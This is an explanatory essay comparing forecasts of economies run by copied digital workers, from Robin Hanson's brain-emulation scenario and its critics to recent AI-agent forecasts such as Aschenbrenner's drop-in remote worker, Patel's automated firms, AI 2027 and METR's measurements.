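# Forecasts of economies built on copied digital workers

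## What would an economy of copied workers be?

In an economy of copied workers, software does most of the jobs that people do now, and an employer who needs another skilled worker copies one instead of training one. The economist Robin Hanson has written the longest description of such an economy, in which the software reproduces particular human brains. Newer forecasts start from the kind of artificial intelligence (AI) that companies already sell. Some describe AI agents that replace remote employees, and others describe whole firms with no human staff. All of these accounts have implications for how often new firms start, how strongly competition selects among them, and how much the workers differ from one another.

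In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) gives the example of a contract lawyer who exists as software, and someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She keeps her job, her spouse and her paintings. The copy starts without them, but it knows contract law exactly as well as she does, and if it is made overnight, it can look for clients in the morning.

A law firm that wants a human for the same post can hire a lawyer trained elsewhere, which leaves another employer one short, or wait for a student to finish university, law school and several years of junior work. Either way, the supply of experienced contract lawyers barely changes in a year. Copying the software lawyer adds one, for the price of making the copy and then of the hardware, energy and support that keep it running. The copy could even borrow the money for its hardware and repay the loan from its fees. Hanson expects copying to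 continue until lawyers' wages have fallen to about the lowest that any willing copier accepts.

In Hanson's account, even a perfect copy of a worker would need some training in a new office, because every job differs a little from the last and people learn most of a new one by working beside colleagues. Copying also suits some trades better than others. Hanson thinks that a large number of standardised contract lawyers might have an advantage in building a reputation, but that a large group of near-identical minds could do worse in work that rewards creativity.

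### What a copy carries over

The lawyer in Hanson's example is an emulation, which is software that reproduces the working of a particular human brain closely enough to do that person's job. Hanson called this an "upload" in 1994 and an "em" in *The Age of Em* (2016). To make one, technicians would take a brain apart, record the state and connections of every small unit in it, such as a cell or synapse, and run a model of the whole on a computer. They would not need to know why that arrangement produces a good lawyer, just as programmers can move a program to a new machine without understanding it, so long as they understand the language it is written in.

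A copy of an em starts with the original's memories and mental habits, and the two diverge as their experiences differ. Hanson calls all the ems copied from one human a clan. A spur is a copy made for a short task and then ended or retired. The lawyer might make one in the morning to read a long lease and end it by evening.

The core of an AI agent is a model, a large file of numbers that a developer sets by training on text and other data rather than by copying a particular person. Software around the model lets it use tools and work through a task in many steps. A developer can run thousands of copies of the model, called instances, from the same file. Each instance starts with the skill that training produced, but without what other instances have learned on the job. Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Situational Awareness*, compared OpenAI's GPT-4 model to a smart new hire five minutes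 after arrival, who has not read the company's documents or talked to the team. He also noted that developers had no equivalent of the way people turn short-term learning into long-term skill through practice. To copy an agent that already knows the office, an employer therefore has to copy its notes, files and message history along with the model, and those records contain only what the agent or someone else saved.

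Aschenbrenner, who used to work at OpenAI, expected developers to get past this. The result would be a drop-in remote worker, an AI agent that can take over a remote employee's job without the employer reorganising the work. It would be introduced to the company like a new employee, message its colleagues and work on its own for weeks to finish a project. Most of the economic effect depends on employers not having to reorganise. Weaker systems need a lot of tedious adaptation before they earn much. He thought it plausible that agents that don't need this adaptation would arrive before it was finished, in which case the gains would come fairly suddenly. Anthropic already advises customers of one workplace agent to brief it "like a capable new hire", according to *I Think AGI Just Happened*, a post on Daniel Miessler's blog.

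An automated firm is one whose workers and managers are all AI systems. Humans may still own it or sit on its board, as they do in the first such companies in *Looking back from 2041*, an imagined history of business posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025) that such a company could duplicate a whole team that has worked well together, with its skills, judgment and tacit knowledge (the know-how that nobody writes down) intact. He also says that AI firms, unlike human ones, can clone their culture and the way they operate.

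Some of what makes a firm valuable would not be copied along with its workers. A duplicate of a company would lack the original's customers, premises and licences. A rival that copied equally good engineers would also lack the data on which the original trained its products. Patel expects such data and intellectual property to become a firm's main protection once labour is easy to copy.

### From uploads to automated firms

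Hanson's essay, dated 8 March 1994, appeared in the magazine *Extropy*. He started from the premise that designing an intelligent system from scratch might prove so hard that engineers would copy a brain first. In a footnote, however, he allowed that the computers of 1994 might already be good enough for a slow AI that had little to do with the physical world, such as an AI contract lawyer.

*The Age of Em* came out on 1 June 2016, and a revised paperback with four new sections and 18% more text followed on 5 June 2018. In the book, Hanson expands the essay into a description of a complete society, from the cooling pipes of its cities to its marriages. He keeps the essay's premise but makes it more definite, assuming that when ems arrive, other approaches to AI will have come less than halfway to human ability.

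By 2022, Holden Karnofsky had made a less detailed case in *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*. He credits Hanson's book as an inspiration but finds it overly specific in many places, and does not expect a real world of digital people to have much in common with it. He keeps its economic core and thinks that minds anyone could copy instantly and accurately, with some copies lasting only as long as a task, would bring unprecedented growth. He uses mind uploading as his central case because it is easy to picture, but thinks other ways of duplicating human minds would have similar effects, given enough control over what those minds experience.

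Later forecasts did not rely on brain emulation. Aschenbrenner's essays of June 2024 predicted a drop-in remote worker by extending trends in computing power and algorithms to 2027, and imagined automated AI researchers equivalent to perhaps 100 million humans. Patel's essay, which he developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, followed in January 2025, and the economics blog Marginal Revolution, in *The wisdom of Dwarkesh* (2025), recommended it as "important throughout". Patel writes about firms, and says explicitly that he does not mean emulations of existing humans. Hiring and training hold human companies back, and he claims that firms free of both would grow, improve and "be selected-for at unprecedented speed".

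### Scenarios and forecasts

These authors make different kinds of claims. Hanson told an interviewer, in MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), that his book analyses what the world looks like "if this is the first kind of cheap human level AI", which makes it a scenario. The IPCC, the United Nations' climate panel, defines a scenario in its *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) as a coherent and plausible description of a possible future with no likelihood attached, whereas a forecast indicates the outcome that somebody considers most likely.

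Hanson builds his scenario by assuming that emulations are cheap and then applying standard results from economics and other sciences. When one option is clearly the most likely, he chooses it. Otherwise he tends to choose the one that is simplest to analyse. In his *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, Anders Sandberg recalls the standard objection to such work, that each added detail makes the story more compelling but the exact story less probable. Hanson concedes this, and in a passage Sandberg quotes, he puts the chance of his exact scenario at "much less than one in a thousand". He still expects the analysis to be useful in at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and in at least 10% regardless.

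Dividing the second figure by the first gives about one in three, but that is the chance Hanson gives his assumptions only if both figures are exact and the book is useless wherever the assumptions fail. He doesn't commit himself to either condition. A reviewer on the blog Bayesian Investor gave Hanson maybe a 15% chance of being basically right about the timing of other kinds of AI, even granting what he assumes about ems.

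If AI agents come before ems, Hanson's condition fails, but much of his economics may still hold. His central argument is that once workers are software, owners can turn capital almost directly into labour, and the economy probably grows radically. Sandberg thinks this holds for both ems and AI. Conclusions that depend on ems having human minds are less likely to carry over to AI agents. For instance, we can infer little about an AI agent with no human original from Hanson's claim that ems would be comfortable making spurs.

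In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander gives both probabilities and dates. He puts the chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. Aschenbrenner gives a date but no probability. He calls human-level AI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and warns that the error bars are large. *Looking back from 2041* gives many dates but says at the end that it is not a prediction.

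Patel presents his essay as loose speculation and is 25% sure that it "roughly describes how firms of AGIs will actually work". He defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can do basically anything a human can. The 25% applies once such AI exists and doesn't indicate when that will be. Combining it with Alexander's even odds of AGI by 2034 gives about a one in eight chance that Patel's firms will exist by then. This estimate is too high, because Alexander sets a lower bar for AGI than Patel does and companies would need some time to take on the new form.

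### Three things to measure

These forecasts differ so much that they are hard to compare as a whole. It is easier to compare them on a few quantities that also make sense for ordinary human firms.

The founding rate is the number of new firms started in a year as a share of existing firms. A city with 200 restaurants where 20 new ones open has a founding rate of 10%. A second branch of an existing restaurant does not count, and this distinction is important once workers are easy to copy. Patel imagines an AI version of Elon Musk filling many posts inside a company, which would make the company bigger without founding a new one. He also imagines copied talent as the template for "a new descendant organization", which could be a new firm or another division of the old one.

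Selection intensity is how far one round of unequal growth and failure shifts the average of a trait among firms, measured in standard deviations of the trait (a standard deviation measures how widely values spread around their average). Suppose customers at five equally busy coffee shops wait 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 minutes. The average wait is 4 minutes and the standard deviation is about 1.4. If the slowest shop closes, the average among the remaining four drops to 3.5 minutes, a shift of roughly a third of a standard deviation. If the fastest shop also takes over all the lost customers, the average customer waits 3.2 minutes, a shift of more than half a standard deviation. If a burst pipe had instead closed one of the five shops at random, the expected average would not have changed, so a high failure rate is not by itself strong selection. A shift lasts only if new shops resemble the successful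 ones. Heritability measures this resemblance as the share of a parent firm's difference from the average that its offspring firms keep.

Worker diversity is the number of distinct minds or models doing the work, weighted by the share each does. If a translation agency has ten translators but one of them handles 90% of the documents, its worker diversity is much closer to one than to ten. A thousand fresh copies of the contract lawyer would count as one mind, and it is debatable how much experience they would need before they should count as separate minds.

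The forecasters seldom put figures on any of this. Hanson comes closest on diversity. He predicts that most wages would go to the 1,000 most productive clans, and in the MIT IDE interview he said that most ems would be copies of the best few hundred humans. He also writes that the em world would eliminate less productive entities more quickly than ours does, but not how much more quickly. He predicts that em firms would be larger than ours without giving a rate at which they would be founded. Patel gives no number for his "unprecedented speed". *Looking back from 2041* describes a clear majority of new companies as essentially AI-run, but doesn't give a founding rate either. Most of the figures therefore have to be derived from the premises, chiefly what a copy costs to run and how faithfully it keeps what made the original good. A figure derived this way can be wrong even if everything Hanson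 and Patel predicted is right.

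## Why does Hanson expect a few hundred minds to do most of the work for little more than running costs?

In Hanson's example of the contract lawyer, copying continues until fees fall to the lowest level at which anyone is still willing to make copies. Hanson reasons that the lawyer would be willing to copy herself if she expected the copy to find its life worth living, which depends on whether its fees, after any loan repayments, would cover some minimum standard of living. She may like the company of copies or dislike competing with them, but these feelings only change the income at which she would stop copying herself.

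Other software lawyers face the same choice. As fees fall, those with higher minimum fees stop copying themselves, until only those with the lowest continue. The result would be the same even if most people refused to make copies, as long as a few capable people agreed and there were too many of them to collude to keep fees up. Many of the original lawyers would be out of work even though the total number of lawyers had risen, and a large share of those working would be copies of a single person.

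The same reasoning applies to trades that no em has learned yet. If the wage in a trade is high enough to repay the cost of learning it, an em can borrow the money and make a copy to learn the trade. Hanson expects this to happen even if scanning a brain is very expensive or few people volunteer, though more slowly.

For this to work, factories must be able to make em hardware quickly, or there will be nowhere to run the copies. Employers must also be about as happy with a copy as with anybody else, and nobody must stop the copying by law or by force. In a 2006 debate with Hughes, Hanson explained that economists usually start from a case with little regulation because it is the simplest to vary, and that this doesn't mean they recommend it.

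Bill Woolsey, a reader commenting on the economics site Econlib (2016), asked why anyone would want so many ems. In the old story about population and wages, sexual desire leads to large families, which push wages down to subsistence. Ems have no such drive, and it makes little sense to build hardware just because the software to fill it is free. But Hanson's argument doesn't depend on such a drive. As long as a copy earns more than it costs, someone profits, whether the copy, the original or the lender. Woolsey also asked what all these workers would produce, and Hanson replied on Econlib that a subsistence economy mostly produces what it needs to subsist, which for ems means computers, energy, cooling, buildings and communication lines.

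In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Hanson built a formal model of how machines affect the absolute level of human wages. At first, machines take only the jobs where they have the strongest advantage, and human wages rise because the remaining work becomes more productive. Once machines do most jobs, wages can fall as fast as the price of computers. Epoch AI argues more recently, in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, that AI in general could drive wages down if some essential input is scarce and hard to expand through investment. As more workers share the same land or machinery, each one adds less, and the wage drops towards the cost of keeping a worker going.

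If investment can expand every input to production, each extra worker may keep adding a lot to output. The wage would still match the rental price of an em's hardware, but that price includes interest, and interest rates are likely to be high in an economy growing very fast. So Hanson's conclusion that wages end up close to running costs is safer than the conclusion that they end up tiny.

### What one more worker costs

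In an interview for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson gave the wage as a sum of three costs. In symbols, the yearly wage for a type of job is

w = h + T/n + c

Here h is the cost of renting and running enough hardware for one em, T is the cost of training an em for the job, n is the number of trained copies that share the training cost, and c is the extra payoff needed to get two productive ems to compete for the job.

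Suppose h is $10,000 a year and T is $1,000,000, and the clan has to earn all of T back within one year. Leaving c aside for the moment, the wage a clan needs depends on how many copies it can find work for:

| Trained copies | Training cost per copy | Wage needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $100,000 | $110,000 |
| 100 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| 1,000 | $1,000 | $11,000 |
| 100,000 | $10 | $10,010 |

A clan with ten lawyers may be just as good at law as a clan with 100,000, but it has to charge about eleven times as much. Having more time to recover the money helps only partly, because over ten years of work the small clan would still need $20,000 a year for each lawyer.

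Large clans can also afford better training. Hanson expects ems to want consistent workers but trainees who vary a lot, because a clan can train several copies and then duplicate only the best. If our clan trained ten lawyers and kept one, its training bill would rise to $10 million. With the cost spread over 100,000 copies, the nine extra trainees would add $90 to each copy's wage, so they are worth having if the best of the ten is 1% better than a typical one. They would add $900,000 if the clan made only ten copies.

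Copies who bid against each other for clients would not recover the T/n term. Once the training is done, one more lawyer costs only $10,000, so their bidding would drive the wage down to that, and whoever paid for the training would lose the whole million. Software companies have the same problem and solve it by charging well above the cost of an extra copy. Hanson suggested in 1994 that families of copies might do the same by deciding centrally how many copies to make. In *Boost For Being Best*, a blog post with draft text for the paperback of his book, he says that clans that cannot coordinate disappear because they don't cover fixed costs such as training and marketing. The formula therefore describes competition between clans, each of which acts as a single seller of its own labour.

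That post also has a calculation that helps with c. The best clan at a job can demand a bonus equal to its productivity lead over the second best, but if it asks for more, the employer will switch. Hanson assumes that talent follows a normal distribution and infers its effect on output from the spread of today's wages. The best of ten billion people would then be four to five times as productive as the median person but only a little over 3% more productive than the runner-up. On a wage of $10,010, the bonus is about $300, which Hanson calculates is equivalent to 20 extra minutes of leisure a day.

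He thinks this is an underestimate, because extreme talent is probably more spread out than a normal distribution implies and the top two clans might collude against the third. The five richest people in the world have each been about 10% richer than the next. A lead of that size would be worth roughly an hour a day, which is still a small reward for being the best in the world.

Hanson expects almost all wages to be within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities by the time technicians have scanned 1,000 people and found 1,000 useful "tweaks". A tweak is a small adjustment to an emulated brain, and he assumes that engineers can manage little more than that because they still don't understand how brains are organised. Pairing each person with one tweak gives a million candidates, which makes it easier to believe that at least two would be good enough to compete for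 nearly any job. In the example, a factor of four means a wage of $40,000, and a clan gets below that with 34 copies. But nobody has emulated a person, so the factor of four is an educated guess about how quickly competition would lower wages.

Hanson calls ems on such wages poor, but they would not be hungry or sick, since they could spend their free time in comfortable virtual surroundings that cost little to run. He also expects wages to make up a larger share of world income, because there would be an enormous number of ems, even though each would earn very little.

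### Spurs

An em that works eight hours a day also needs hardware for the 16 hours it rests. A spur, which starts in the morning and ends after the day's work, needs hardware only while it works. Hanson told io9 that the spur would therefore incur a third of the hardware cost per hour worked, a saving large enough for most em workers to be such short-lived copies. If hardware costs $10,000 a year, an hour of work costs $3.42 from the em that rests and $1.14 from the spur.

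In his book, Hanson puts the saving at a factor of two or three. The lower figure fits his guess that ems would work perhaps 12 hours a day, since an em that rests for half the day wastes half its hardware time. He expects spurs to do most em work, with many of their tasks taking about an hour.

When a spur reads a lease and then ends, the employer loses whatever it learned about the client. A commenter on Econlib asked why anyone would leave an em running after it had finished a task, and Hanson answered that in many jobs workers learn useful things over time about customers, tools and suppliers. So spurs save the most money in work where today's experience doesn't help tomorrow, and the employer has to keep a longer-lived version of the worker for everything else.

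Employers could retire a spur to a slower speed instead of ending it. Running an em costs roughly in proportion to its speed, so retirement at a thousandth of working speed would cost $10 a year in the example. Hanson thinks ems would see the end of a spur as something they choose not to remember, which is a claim about human psychology under conditions no human has experienced. If he is wrong, employers lose the saving from spurs, but the rest of the wage formula is unaffected.

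### How many clans?

In 1994 Hanson wrote that billions of copies of the "first few dozen uploads" might fill almost all jobs. His later figures were larger. He mentioned a few hundred humans to MIT IDE, and his book has 1,000 clans.

The reasons for these numbers differ too. The 1994 figure applies if scanning a new person costs far more than copying an existing em, or if hardware is so cheap that the earliest ems run very fast. In either case, the first ems would have more experience and lower costs than later ones, and employers would already know what they could do. The later figures depend more on ability. The best human contract lawyer can take only so many clients, so everyone else has to hire someone worse. If she can work in a million offices at once, being 3% better than her rivals may win her most of the market.

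That would suggest a single winner for each job. Hanson expects a few hundred clans overall, partly because of how the sizes of other groups vary. Many of these sizes follow a power law, which means that the number of groups above a given size falls by a fixed factor each time the size goes up tenfold. That factor is ten for a power of one and a hundred for a power of two, so very large groups are much rarer with the higher power.

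In his post *History of Inequality*, Hanson reports a power of about two for the number of people who share a surname and about one for firms, cities and nations. He attributes the difference to whether a group's members succeed together. A good year for a firm helps the whole firm, while one Smith's good year does nothing for the other Smiths, so luck mostly averages out across the family.

A sequel, *The Future of Inequality*, cites a study of 506 food brands in one large urban market in the southwestern United States and 665 sporting goods brands nationwide, leaving out any with less than 1% of their market. Of the 48 product categories with a statistically significant estimate, 83% had a power below one, which means a few big brands held most of the market. The largest market share of any brand was 75%. Hanson thinks a clan would be more like a brand than a family, because its members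 would share a reputation and could govern themselves as a unit. He therefore expects a few clans to dominate each occupation. Across the whole economy, he expects most ems to come from a few hundred well-known clans, and probably no clan to make up more than a third of all ems.

These expectations fit together only for a narrow range of powers. If clan sizes followed a power law exactly and all ten billion humans were candidates, the shares would be roughly as follows:

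| Power | Share of the largest clan | Share of the 300 largest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 27% |
| 0.8 | 22% | 79% |
| 0.5 | 61% | over 99% |

If the power were one, as it is for today's firms and cities, a few hundred clans would not do most of the work. Even if only a million people were candidates, the 300 largest clans would do 44% of it. With a power of one half, which Hanson uses as a round figure for brands, the largest clan's share would be far above his limit of a third. A power of about 0.8 would give a few hundred clans most of the work and keep the largest below that limit, but his evidence for a figure in that range is an analogy with groceries and sports equipment.

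A few clans could dominate each occupation without a few hundred dominating the whole economy. Hanson points out that firms are very concentrated within product categories but much less so overall, and infers that firms do worse when they handle too many categories. Clans might have the same trouble. If the best lawyers, plumbers and chemists are different people, and each of 1,000 occupations has its own three leading clans, there could be 3,000 important clans rather than 300. Hanson expects fewer because people who deal with the same few hundred personalities all their lives would get to know them well and prefer them to strangers, and because he expects the leading clans to discriminate against rarer ones.

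### Who gets copied?

Hanson describes the typical em as about as elite as a billionaire, a head of state or an Olympic gold medallist. He infers from research on today's most productive people that ems would also tend to be smart, hard-working, married, religious and morning people. The first scans would destroy the brain and would be taken from people at the peak of their careers. Later scans would be of young people, who are better at learning.

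Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's, thinks Hanson has picked the wrong people. In a June 2016 review on Econlib, he asked why employers wouldn't instead copy the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics who have hardly any personal life and serve without complaint. Hanson repeatedly reasons that ems will do what humans do because they are copies of humans. Caplan argued that if employers choose a tiny and very unusual group of humans, most of what Hanson infers about em society is roughly the opposite of what would happen.

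Caplan also expects most ems to be slaves in effect. In the exchange that *Caplan Debate Status* summarises, he argues that the people who make the first ems will decide whose brain to copy and what conditions the copy wakes up in, and that few of them will regard an em as human. Cost would then lead them to select for docility. He writes in *Robin's Turing Test* that a docile slave is cheaper to own because a rebellious one has to be threatened and punished.

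Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em* that threats of pain seem to work only for the most routine physical labour, and that they are not what motivates the few hundred most productive people alive, who are the best available model for ems. Caplan answered on Econlib that research on motivation mostly studies people who are free to quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists were not, and they built a bomb quickly in fear of their lives. He added that a slave-owner who doesn't know what his workers can do will set some quotas too high and punish people for nothing, but that with thousands of copies of the same person, he would know very accurately what to demand.

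That is a clever point about copying, but one weapons programme is weak evidence about work in general. Caplan agreed that Soviet and Nazi slaves were usually unproductive, which he attributed to the camps being run more to crush enemies than to produce output. Hanson has a good argument about the first ems. The first scans are destructive, so either the first people scanned volunteer because they expect decent treatment, or someone has to kill them against their will. His case is weaker for later copies, which an owner could make without asking anyone.

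Hanson challenged Caplan to check five random pages of the book. *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson's post on the result, reports that Caplan judged him 80% wrong. Hanson set aside four of Caplan's 23 quotations, two of them because he thought Caplan had misread them, and counted 12 disagreements among the other 19, or 63%. Half of those came from the premise that ems are robot-like, and without it he would be only 31% wrong by Caplan's standards. Five pages are too few to support a firm conclusion, but they indicate that much of the disagreement is about this one premise. Caplan later said that "a large majority" of ems would effectively be slaves with little human personality.

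The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander had a darker version of the same worry. Hanson's reply, *Alexander on Age of Em*, quotes him as expecting ems to be "lobotomized and drugged" until they are no longer human in any useful sense. Hanson objected that people who concentrate on their work are still people, and gave Alexander as an example.

This objection does little damage to the wage argument. Docile ems would accept low pay more readily than proud ones, and enslaved ems would cost their owners only the hardware and training. Hanson himself came close to Caplan's view in a 1994 essay, where he expected investors to look for "the few capable people with the most extreme and pliable values". The objection does threaten Hanson's detailed sociology of ems. In an assessment on Econlib, Caplan called it silly to talk about ems' love lives and religion, and concluded that ems would differ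 only modestly from other kinds of advanced AI.

### Doubling every month

Hanson estimates that an em economy would double every few weeks, and he uses one month as a working figure for the rest of the book. At that rate it would grow about 4,000-fold in a year. The main reason, which also keeps wages down, is that factories could make workers as fast as they make machines, so growth would depend on how fast factories could reproduce themselves. Today, a country that doubled its factories without doubling its workers would leave many machines idle, and a new worker takes two decades to raise. Hanson doesn't think the speed of em minds matters much to the growth rate.

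In a passage that Caplan quotes on Econlib, Hanson estimates how long a factory needs to reproduce itself, starting from a 3D printer that can print about half of its own components in three days. If the other half took equally long, the printer could reproduce itself in a week, and if it took ten times as long, in five weeks. But the half that it cannot print probably includes its electronics, and em hardware is nearly all electronics. The calculation also covers only the making of parts, and mines, power stations and buildings would have to multiply at the same pace.

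Hanson's other estimate comes from history. He estimates that the human population doubled about every 250,000 years when people foraged and about every 1,000 years when they farmed, and that the industrial economy has doubled about every 15 years. Growth sped up roughly 250-fold in the first transition and 67-fold in the second. Another jump in that range would cut the doubling time to about three to twelve weeks. Hanson's own calculation gives one week to one month. He calls this a weak clue, but one of the few concrete ones available.

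Caplan called monthly doubling of the economy Hanson's "single craziest claim" and said he would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's growth rate. Later, on Econlib, he agreed that an em economy would replace inefficient arrangements faster than ours does, but expected this to add only a few percentage points to annual growth. Even if ems arrive, he considers one in a million a generous estimate of the odds of monthly doubling, because he expects hundreds of bottlenecks, including zoning rules, natural resources and good locations.

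Hanson answered that someone could have made the same argument before farming or industry, and that such obstacles delayed those eras but didn't prevent them. His book is about what happens after the obstacles are gone. Caplan replied on Econlib that an economy that doubles every month has to overcome new bottlenecks that arrive sooner with each doubling. In the short assessment he went further and wrote that the world economy would never double even in a year. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, asked in the Econlib comments which bottleneck no amount of technological progress could double in a year. He thought Caplan could only mean that advanced molecular manufacturing was impossible.

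The two historical jumps are good evidence that growth rates can change by much more than Caplan allows. But there are only two, and they differ by a factor of almost four, so they are weak evidence for any particular doubling time. Caplan's bottlenecks seem to me a stronger objection to a doubling time of a month than to one of a year.

The wage argument does not depend on monthly doubling. Suppose zoning makes em hardware scarce and raises its rent from $10,000 to $50,000 a year. Fewer ems would exist, and each would earn a little over $50,000, but nearly all the increase would go to whoever owned the hardware and the land under it. Wages would still be close to running costs. If hardware were slow to build, wages would take longer to reach that level.

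### Could limits on copying keep wages up?

James Hughes, a bioethicist, attacked Hanson's 1994 essay in his book *Citizen Cyborg* (2004) as a "dismal, elitist utopia". The two argued about it by email in spring 2006. Hughes complained that Hanson treated low wages as a fact of nature, when safety laws, taxes and minimum wages also affect what people earn. He wanted a basic income, limits on how many copies uploads could make, and labour laws such as a rule that every upload must keep at least 30% of its computing time for itself. Hanson protested that he was forecasting, not recommending, and that the essay had suggested taxing uploads and giving the money to people who would otherwise lose out.

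Hanson said that any policy that raised upload wages a lot would prevent most uploads from existing. Hughes agreed and compared it to laws that send children to school instead of to work, which also reduce the economic incentive to have children. He didn't object to this result, because he thinks people who don't exist yet have no rights. Hanson thinks that creating someone whose life is worth living is good, so he counts the missing uploads as a loss, though not necessarily a decisive one.

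The effect on pay would depend on the limit. With a minimum wage of $30,000 in the earlier example, employers would hire only those lawyers whose work was worth that much, and each lawyer would earn almost $20,000 more than they cost to train and run. A tax of $5,000 on each copy would also reduce the number of lawyers, but it would raise the wage only to $15,010, and the government would take the extra $5,000. A cap on copies would raise the wage to whatever the last employer in the queue was willing to pay. So limits that people obeyed would block Hanson's result, and he writes that strong global coordination could prevent it.

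His doubt is about enforcement. In *Min Em Wage Enslaves?*, he imagines ems that cost $10 a year to create in a market where the wage is $100. Anyone with a hidden computer could then make a large profit from stolen copies. He cites the economist Paul Krugman, who argued that enslaving someone is pointless unless free workers earn well above the cost of feeding, housing and clothing them. Serfdom had died out in crowded medieval Europe, but it arose in Russia after new land opened up in the 16th century and made labour scarce. By this logic, low wages protect ems from slavery. At a wage of $10,010, an owner who stole a trained lawyer would save only $10 a year, plus any bonus the lawyer would have earned for being the best.

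Hanson concludes that the authorities would have to inspect every object that might house a computer, and that regulation could hardly raise upload wages above ten times their natural level. He gives no calculation for the factor of ten. He also told io9 that if most countries were cautious about the first ems, the em economy would develop in the few places that weren't, and those places would soon dominate the world.

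Hidden copies are probably the smaller of the two problems. To pull down wages across an economy, they would have to do a substantial share of its work, and Hanson expects ems to live in a few dense, hot cities where cooling pipes take up about half the volume. Inspectors would find such a city more easily than a computer in a basement. A country that openly allowed copying would be much harder to deal with, because its ems could sell their work abroad at whatever wage they liked. Other countries would have to keep that work out or persuade its government to adopt the same limits.

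## Are AI agents becoming the copyable workers that emulations were meant to be?

Hanson's scenario depends on his premise that brain emulations will arrive while other kinds of AI are still less than halfway to human ability. If capable AI comes first, nobody needs to scan human brains to create digital workers.

Hanson based this on how slowly AI seemed to be improving. Over several years he asked experienced AI researchers how far their own subfields had come towards human ability in the previous 20 years. They typically said 5% to 10%, and at that pace the whole distance would take two to four centuries. He thought cheap ems might be possible within about a century, so they could still arrive before AI reached human ability.

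That estimate assumes that progress is steady and that researchers know how far they have to go. In a later interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Hanson compared ems with large language models, the text-trained models behind today's AI agents. He talked about reaching full human-level AI in the next 60 to 90 years, much sooner than two centuries but late enough to still give ems a chance. He also argued that benchmarks are a poor guide to what AI does in the economy, and that automation grows steadily even while computing power grows exponentially.

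Emulation research has also advanced, but it started far behind AI agents. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the diagram into a computer model that predicted which neurons respond when a fly tastes sugar and which ones make it extend its mouthparts. The model gives every neuron the same simple electrical behaviour, and it cannot learn. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, with about 200,000 cells and half a billion connections.

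A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 600,000 times as many as the fly's. Size is only part of the difficulty. An employer would want an em to remember contract law, for example, and neither project tried to recover what an animal had learned. AI agents already do some contract law. Hanson's premise that ems would come first now looks very unlikely to hold unless AI progress stalls for decades. AI might do the research that makes ems possible, but those ems would enter an economy that already had capable AI.

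### Forecasts without brain scans

Aschenbrenner's 2024 forecast of a drop-in remote worker assumed that existing trends would continue for a few more years, and it didn't require brain scans. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues published in April 2025, also specifies how many copies would run. In March 2027, its fictional company runs 200,000 copies of a coding agent, which together do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders sped up 30-fold. By September, it has 300,000 copies of a better model, thinking at about 50 times human speed.

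Multiplying the number of copies by their speed gives the equivalent of 1.5 million top coders in March and 15 million human-speed thinkers in September. Hanson's typical working em is even faster, at about 1,000 times human speed. But even in this very aggressive scenario, the March workforce speeds up the company's progress on algorithms only about fourfold, because other parts of the research become bottlenecks and each extra coder adds less.

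The *AI 2027* forecasters later moved their dates back. In August 2026 Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than lose the AI, even if those researchers were the best in the world. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) brought the dates forward again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down, and they give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

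METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) changed the minds of Lifland and colleagues most. Anthropic had given METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, unusual access. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Four-fifths of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would have raised the pace to roughly 1.7 times normal. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%.

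They then extrapolated several trends to forecast when the superhuman researcher would arrive. A simple projection of AI's research judgment gave July or September 2027, and one based on how much staff say AI helps them gave mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to cases that match METR's estimate, gave February 2027. The agreement among these forecasts is weaker evidence than it appears, because several start from the same estimate and nearly all rely on data about one company. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

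*Looking back from 2041* has a much slower timetable and no drop-in workers. In its imagined history, companies reorganise their work into standard sequences that are easy to automate, and use a specialised agent briefly for a single step. The first companies without human workers appear in 2032 and are mostly gimmicks. Technological progress in the early 2030s is only 1.5 to 2 times as fast as it was a decade earlier.

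If work develops like that, employers will copy procedures more than workers. Early evidence fits both possibilities. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, studied people who use Codex, OpenAI's tool for delegating work to agents. More than 10% of them manage at least three agents at once at some point each week, much as a supervisor manages staff. But 26.6% use "skills", reusable instructions for a complex workflow, which are closer to the procedures in the 2041 story.

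### How much of a job can an agent do?

Aschenbrenner's remote worker was supposed to finish weeks-long projects on its own. The best-known measure of how close agents are to this is the 50% time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task at which an agent should succeed half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a human expert. METR times experts on more than a hundred software tasks, gives the same tasks to the agent, and fits a curve relating the agent's success to the human time.

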